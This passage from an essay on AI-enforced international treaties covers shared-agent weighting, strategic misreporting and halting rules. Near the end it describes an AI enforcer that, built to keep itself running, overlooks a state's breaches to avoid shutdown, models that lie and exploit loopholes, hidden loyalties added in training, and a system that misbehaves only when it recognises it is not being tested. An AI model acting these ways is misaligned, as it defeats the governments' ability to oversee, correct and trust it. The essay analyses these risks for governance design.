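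Under this plan, governments would enforce the agreement themselves, so they would have no shared enforcer to switch off. They would use sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a forbidden project if they had to. The United States and China would each keep independent means of checking compliance, so neither would have to rely on the other or on a common inspectorate.

If the two founding members had equal votes and had to agree, each could block any change to the rules. The plan prohibits training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. If the members deadlocked over lowering that limit, the ban would weaken as methods improved, because developers could build more capable models with the same amount of computing. If efficiency doubled every year despite the plan's restrictions on research, after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations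 today, about the amount that went into the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Another approach avoids a shared agent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* considers agreements that depend on states' own AI agents complying with certain standards. Each agent would still work for one government, but other governments would have to monitor how that government deploys and directs its agents, which it may find intolerably intrusive.

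### When governments expect different things

Two governments that share an AI system have to settle how much weight it gives to the interests of each. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that if the governments disagree about what will happen, both can do better than they would under a fixed ratio such as fifty-fifty.

Suppose an AI system divides the time on a computing centre that A and B own together. Each state values all of the time at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0. A is 90 per cent sure that a third country will start a banned project this year, and B is 90 per cent sure that it won't. An equal split is worth 20 to each. If the system instead gives all the time to A when the project appears and all of it to B when it doesn't, each state expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet. (The numbers are from Critch and Russell, whose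 example is two people sharing a cake and disagreeing about its colour.)

No fixed weights would produce the bet. If A's interests count for between one-third and two-thirds of the total, the system always splits the time equally. Outside that range, it gives everything to the same state whatever the third country does.

The general result concerns policies that are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would look better to one state without looking worse to another. To follow such a policy, the system must use each state's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that state. It must also change the weights as evidence comes in. At any time, each state's weight is proportional to

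initial weight × probability that the state's beliefs gave to everything observed so far.

Suppose the two states start with equal weights, and A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance each month that satellites will find an undeclared data centre, while B puts it at 30 per cent. Neither revises its estimate as the results arrive. Each discovery doubles A's weight relative to B's. After discoveries in three consecutive months, A's interests have eight times the weight of B's, or 89 per cent of the total. If the states had shared the same beliefs, the weights would have stayed equal, as an older theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies.

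The system is doing exactly what both states asked for, so there is no slack. But it would look like capture to B's next government, because the system increasingly favours A, and B never voted for that month by month. Only the original agreement and the record of observations could show that it isn't capture.

B may also want to leave the agreement once it has lost the bet. Critch and Russell note that the contract helps only if the principals still honour it after the bets are settled. They leave for later work the case where principals keep some control over the system, which matters here. In the computing example, if B can halt the system alone and would rather see the centre closed than in A's hands, A cannot count on collecting its 30. A would then have done better to accept the equal split.

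The theorem also assumes that the states know each other's beliefs and don't try to influence the evidence. Both assumptions may fail for rival governments. If discoveries raise A's weight, B has a reason to hide data centres from the satellites, and A has a reason to plant evidence of them. Critch and Russell still hope that research on shared systems will make joint ownership more attractive to rival nations than a race to build separate ones, which would leave each less time to make its own system safe.

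### Why a government might misreport its wishes

No treaty covers every case, so the enforcer would sometimes have to infer what the governments want. Suppose it averages their reports. On the river agency's scale of inspection from 0 to 100, A wants 20 and B wants 60, so honest reports produce 40. If B claims to want 100, the average rises to 60, which is what B wants. A can respond by claiming 0, which brings the average down to 50. Neither can now gain by changing its report. The system is then badly wrong about what the governments want, because their reports are 100 points apart and their actual wishes only 40.

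In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study this problem in AI systems that infer what people value by watching them act. The system tries to maximise the total benefit to the people it observes. A system that serves one person has the same goal as that person, but when it serves several, each gains if the system overestimates how much he or she cares.

They use a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that such manipulation is hard to rule out. If people's actions during the learning stage have little direct effect on them, only two kinds of rule always give each person a best course of action that doesn't depend on what the others do. One kind lets a single person decide, and the other allows only two possible outcomes. Letting the system choose by lottery adds only random mixtures of rules much like these.

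Another simulation modeled two people guiding a robot around a small grid. The second person did best by acting honestly when the first valued something the second also liked, but did better by acting out a false preference when the first cared only about something of no value to the second. These are just two pairings in a toy world, but they suggest that principals are more tempted to mislead a shared system as their wishes diverge.

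A follow-up from the same year, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a computer can quickly work out the most effective false demonstration against a common learning method. It also examines a remedy, learning from behaviour that has real consequences for the person. It calculates that in a plurality vote among three people with three options, a voter could gain by misrepresenting their preferences in a third of all possible cases. The share drops to a ninth if voters care as much about the direct results of their own choice as about what the system does afterwards. A treaty might apply this by giving more weight to limits that a government has already imposed on its own laboratories than to its speeches about limits.

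Gibbard's theorem applies when preferences can take almost any form, and Fickinger and colleagues mention an exception for simpler ones. If the five river states disagree only about how strict inspections should be, the system can adopt the middle of the levels they report, which is 50. The state that wants 90 then gains nothing by claiming 100. With two states, the system can adopt the lower level. Governments therefore have a reason to keep the agreement narrow, because the exception no longer applies once the system has to weigh inspections against trade, secrecy and military advantage.

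### Who may switch it off?

A halting rule determines whether the system keeps running when governments disagree about whether it still works properly. To compare three rules, suppose that each of five states has a 10 per cent chance in any year of wanting to stop a system that is working properly, perhaps because it is about to catch that state cheating. If the system develops a fault, each state has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it and voting to stop. The states judge independently, except in the last column, where two of them benefit from the fault and refuse to stop the system.

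| Who can halt the system | Chance of halting a sound system in a year | Chance of halting a faulty system | Chance if the fault benefits two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one state | 41% | Over 99% | 99% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 94% | 51% |
| Only all five together | 0.001% | 33% | 0% |

If any one state can halt the system, a fault is unlikely to last, but the agreement is also unlikely to last. Russia ended the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria by vetoing its renewal, and a state with an off switch would not have to wait for a renewal date. It could also demand favours by threatening to halt the system. A system designed to keep itself running might learn to grant them by overlooking that state's breaches. The agreement would not reassure B about A's growing strength, because A could halt the system in the tenth year.

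Majority rule makes it difficult for a lone cheat to escape. But three states could switch off the system to attack the other two, and a state that expects to be in the minority may refuse to sign. When a fault divides the states, the chance of stopping the system also falls from 94 to 51 per cent, because all three remaining states have to notice the fault and vote to stop the system.

Requiring all five to agree solves the commitment problem best but carries the worst risk, because it gives each member the "reverse veto" that kept the sanctions on Iraq in place. One state that benefits from a fault in the system can keep it running over the objections of the other four. Those four could at least stop applying sanctions, but an enforcer with its own weapons might not need their help.

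If the United States and China were the only members and had equal votes, they could either let each government stop the system alone or require both to agree, which would let each prevent the other from stopping it. Majority voting would not provide a middle option, because a majority would require both votes. They could bring in other countries to hold deciding votes, but each would probably suspect the other's candidates.

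The states could also make a pause easier to order than a shutdown. Any state might be able to pause the system for thirty days, once a year, while a longer halt would need three votes. A single alarmed government could then stop a dangerous act at once, and the system would restart after thirty days if the states deadlocked. But a state could cheat unsupervised during the pause, so the rule suits violations that take months, such as building a large data centre, and would be useless against one that takes a week. Governments could reduce this risk by having human inspectors ready to take over during a pause.

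### How far does the comparison with human institutions go?

The voting model does not depend on whether the agent is human, so an AI system that can act first would have the same stable range as the river director. It might predict the states' votes more accurately than she can, and so act closer to the edge of that range if doing so served its aims.

Vague mandates would also cause trouble, as they have for other institutions. Scher and colleagues want to prohibit research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence", and somebody would have to decide which research does. Finnveden and colleagues think an AI system could preserve the founders' intentions far better than a written text can, because a fresh copy of the original system could judge each new case as the founders would have wished. But if the wording was vague because the founders disagreed, even a perfect record would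 contain incompatible intentions, and the system would have to choose between them, as Hammarskjöld did in the Congo.

An AI system's speed makes this more serious. The Security Council took a year to agree on new inspectors for Iraq. In that time, an AI enforcer that made one decision a minute would make more than 500,000, and governments could not realistically reverse them one by one. They could require it to get approval before any major step, but then a deadlocked board could keep it from responding to a violation. They might do better to write the limits on its actions into the original agreement, while each government can still refuse to sign.

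An AI agency could consist of thousands of copies of one system, so it need not suffer from the rivalries between headquarters and regional offices that made the WHO hard to control. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having many copies with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question and decide by majority vote. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the majority is wrong only 0.9 per cent of the time. But if a flaw inherited from training makes them all err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. Pairing two copies with the same hidden bias would therefore not provide the check that the river agency could get by pairing inspectors from rival states. Monitors that rival governments had built separately would come closer.

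The hardest difference to assess is where the agent's aims come from. When governments appoint an official, they can study her career and have a rough idea of what motivates people like her. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour through training, and Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can adjust the finished system to give it a chosen goal. They point out that AI models in 2025 still lied to users and exploited loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. An enforcer that behaved this way could depart from its mandate even if every government agreed on what it should do. Finnveden and colleagues are more hopeful, though they do not claim that anyone has solved the problem yet. One reason for their hope is that a dominant coalition could accept slow and expensive safety methods that a company racing its competitors could not.

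A government involved in the training might also give the system a hidden loyalty, as American technicians hid antennas in the UN's relay stations in Iraq. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal calls for rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Rivals would find those rules reassuring only if they could check the finished system themselves.

Here an AI system could have an advantage over any human official, because governments could run copies of it through thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal computations. Khrushchev could not examine Hammarskjöld's mind this way. Governments could also tell apart the two river directors who both visit 80 farms, by simulating a board that tolerates 120 and seeing what each does. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a system might recognise some situations as impossible for testers to fake, and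 misbehave only in those. Governments would have to detect this by reading the system's computations, but Scher and colleagues consider today's systems effectively opaque.

Open inspection would also help a government that planned to cheat. With its own copy of the AI system, it could test violations in private until it found one that the system missed. The governments might therefore keep no copies of their own and let a joint team of inspectors run the tests at a guarded site. They would then have to decide who appoints the team, and by what majority.
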